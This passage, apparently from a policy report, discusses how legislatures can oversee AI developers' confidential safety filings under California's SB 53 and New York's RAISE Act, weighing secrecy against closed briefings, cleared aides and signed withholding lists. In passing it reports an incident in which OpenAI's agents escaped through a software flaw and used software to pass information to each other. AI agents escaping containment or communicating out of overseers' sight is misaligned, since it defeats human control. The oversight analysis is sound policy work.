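| Whether a company has filed what it owes | A list of filings received, with companies and dates | The Office of Emergency Services, at least for filings that arrived |
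| Whether a company follows its framework | An audit or an inspection of its records | No one; SB 53 provides for neither |

The remark more likely meant that the missing document was a register like the ones New York and Illinois will publish. Her staff could have answered part of the question without it, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both published frameworks for SB 53. The two companies were apparently treating themselves as covered, though a cautious company might publish a framework before the law required one.

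The easiest thing for the committee to settle would have been whether companies had filed their reports, because Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services was there to answer. Snow said his office "can receive" quarterly risk summaries, but nobody asked whether any had arrived. When asked about incident notices, he didn't give a number, and nobody pressed him. Before every hearing, a committee could ask for a list of companies and filing dates, which would not reveal what the filings contain.

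Only the last question required a new power, because even a complete set of filings could not have shown Bauer-Kahan whether a company was keeping the promises in its framework.

### The developers' case for secrecy

Some secrecy protects the public. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and a full public account in the first few days could have shown criminals how to use it. A risk summary might reveal an unreleased model's abilities to a rival or a foreign government. Companies may also write more frankly, and look harder for problems, if they do not expect their reports to be made public. Arnold and Llerena accept these concerns and want clear confidentiality rules.

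But these reasons do not cover everything in a filing. The number of days a company took to notice an incident would be of little use to an attacker. Other details stop being dangerous once engineers have fixed the flaw. At the August hearing, OpenAI's witness publicly named the software the agents had used to pass information to each other. If the company had put the same facts in an incident notice, California could have kept them secret indefinitely.

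Secrecy also keeps out people who could help. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies asked many of the best questions about it. Arnold and Llerena expect the investigation to go much better because that discussion happened in public.

### Seeing more without publishing everything

A closed briefing is the quickest way for members to hear names and dates that the annual report leaves out, though the official or company giving it would choose what to tell them. California's constitution lets legislative committees meet in private only for a few purposes, such as staffing, litigation and the security of the Capitol, so officials would usually have to brief members individually or in small groups.

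Lawmakers without technical expertise may also be unable to evaluate what they are told in a briefing. In 2003, after a secret briefing on surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme because the rules stopped him from consulting his staff. An AI briefing would have the same problem unless each member could bring an adviser.

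Legislatures could instead let a few cleared staff read the full documents. New York considered similar access for its executive branch. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version gives the oversight role to the new office instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

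Two cleared aides could read the documents on the developer's premises, under the same limits on notes and copies that Illinois allows for auditors. They could then tell the committee whether the hidden text contradicted the published text. Members would have to trust the aides, but the aides would work for the legislature, not the developer.

The cheapest remedy is a signed list of what the developer withheld and why. Lawyers already exchange such lists in court cases when they hold back privileged documents. The descriptions of redactions that SB 53 requires need no signature, and the developer can keep them vague on security grounds. A legislature could require a fuller statement and extend it to risk summaries:

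> We removed 14 of the assessment's 62 pages. Pages 20 to 29 describe a flaw in our test environment, which we will repair by 1 June. Pages 40 to 43 describe how we trained an unreleased model. None of these pages reports a failed safety test. [Name], head of safety, 3 March 2027.

An aide could ask for pages 20 to 29 on 2 June. Signing the sentence about failed tests would be risky if it were false, because anyone who had read the 14 pages, such as a cleared aide, an investigator or an employee, could disprove it.
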